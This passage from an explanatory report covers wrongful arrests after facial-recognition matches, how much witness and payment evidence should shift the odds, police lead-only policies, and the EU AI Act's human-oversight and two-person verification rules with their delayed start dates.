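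In the invented police search above, one reviewer's lead has odds of 27 to 29 of being right, or a 48% chance. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent lookalike 40% of the time. The witness's choice multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the chance that police have the right person to 58%. A payment record that places 90% of guilty suspects at the scene but only 3% of innocent ones would instead multiply the odds by 30, raising the chance from 48% to about 97%. Police should look for evidence like the payment record before they show anyone a line-up.

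The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face-search results. In more than half, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a set of photographs. This happened to Robert Williams in Detroit in 2020, and to Jalil Richardson, who spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors in Jacksonville dropped the charges in May 2026. These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police run or how many wrongful arrests never become public.

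Other cases involved no witness. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that armed agents arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank thefts in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away. She spent six months in jail. Her complaint alleges that a Fargo detective relied on a face-search result without corroborating it, and that no one at the banks had identified her.

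Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma also spent six months in jail, according to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, for bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A letter from the ACLU (2026) quotes the memo in which a bank's investigator passed her name to police in March 2020. In a single sentence, he wrote that the impostor "was later identified" and that an alert had "suggested" Williams through face-recognition software. A detective reading quickly could easily remember only that the impostor had been identified.

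People can also explain away evidence that is better than the aid's. In September 2023, a casino's facial recognition system in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a photo driving licence in a different name from the banned man's. The officer arrested him anyway, suspecting that Killinger had an accomplice at the state's motor vehicle department. According to Killinger's complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened and that such a match needed corroboration.

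Federal judges have reached different decisions in lawsuits over arrests involving face recognition. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that one judge dismissed a suit by Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the judge called the arrest troubling. In November 2026, a judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective over an arrest for cheque fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only allows the case to go ahead.

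Osorio's and Lipps's complaints both refer to policies like the one in Jacksonville Beach. If the complaints are accurate, a rule that a match is "only a lead" did not prevent any of the three arrests. Dillon's lawyers list what the Florida rule left out:

- how to judge whether an image is good enough to search with
- what other evidence officers need before a line-up, and before they apply for a warrant
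- how to assemble a line-up around a suspect whom the software found
- what to tell the judge about the search
- when a supervisor must review the case

Each item is a specific action that a supervisor can later check the officer took. Detroit and Indiana go further by prohibiting arrests based only on a face-search result followed by a photo line-up.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article defines as the tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically.

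Article 14's awareness requirement is modest, given how little warnings helped in tasks with faces. The article sets no limit on how often people may follow wrong recommendations and does not require anyone to measure this. An organisation could therefore comply and still have checkers who accept most of the aid's errors.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for an unknown face. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the two may come from different organisations and that one may be the system's operator. The article does not define "separately", so it is unclear whether the second person may know the first one's verdict. An agency that wants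 two independent judgements should not show the second person that verdict before they have made their own.

This rule does not cover an ordinary passport gate, because the Act treats confirming that someone is who they claim to be as verification, not remote identification. EU or national law can also waive the requirement for a second person as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The police search in the example could fall under that exception, although wrongful arrests are among the most serious errors a second person might prevent.

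None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification. For aids that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, the starting date is 2 August 2028.

Most systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A police force that starts using a search system in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could act on a single reviewer's judgement for almost three years, unless national law forbids it.
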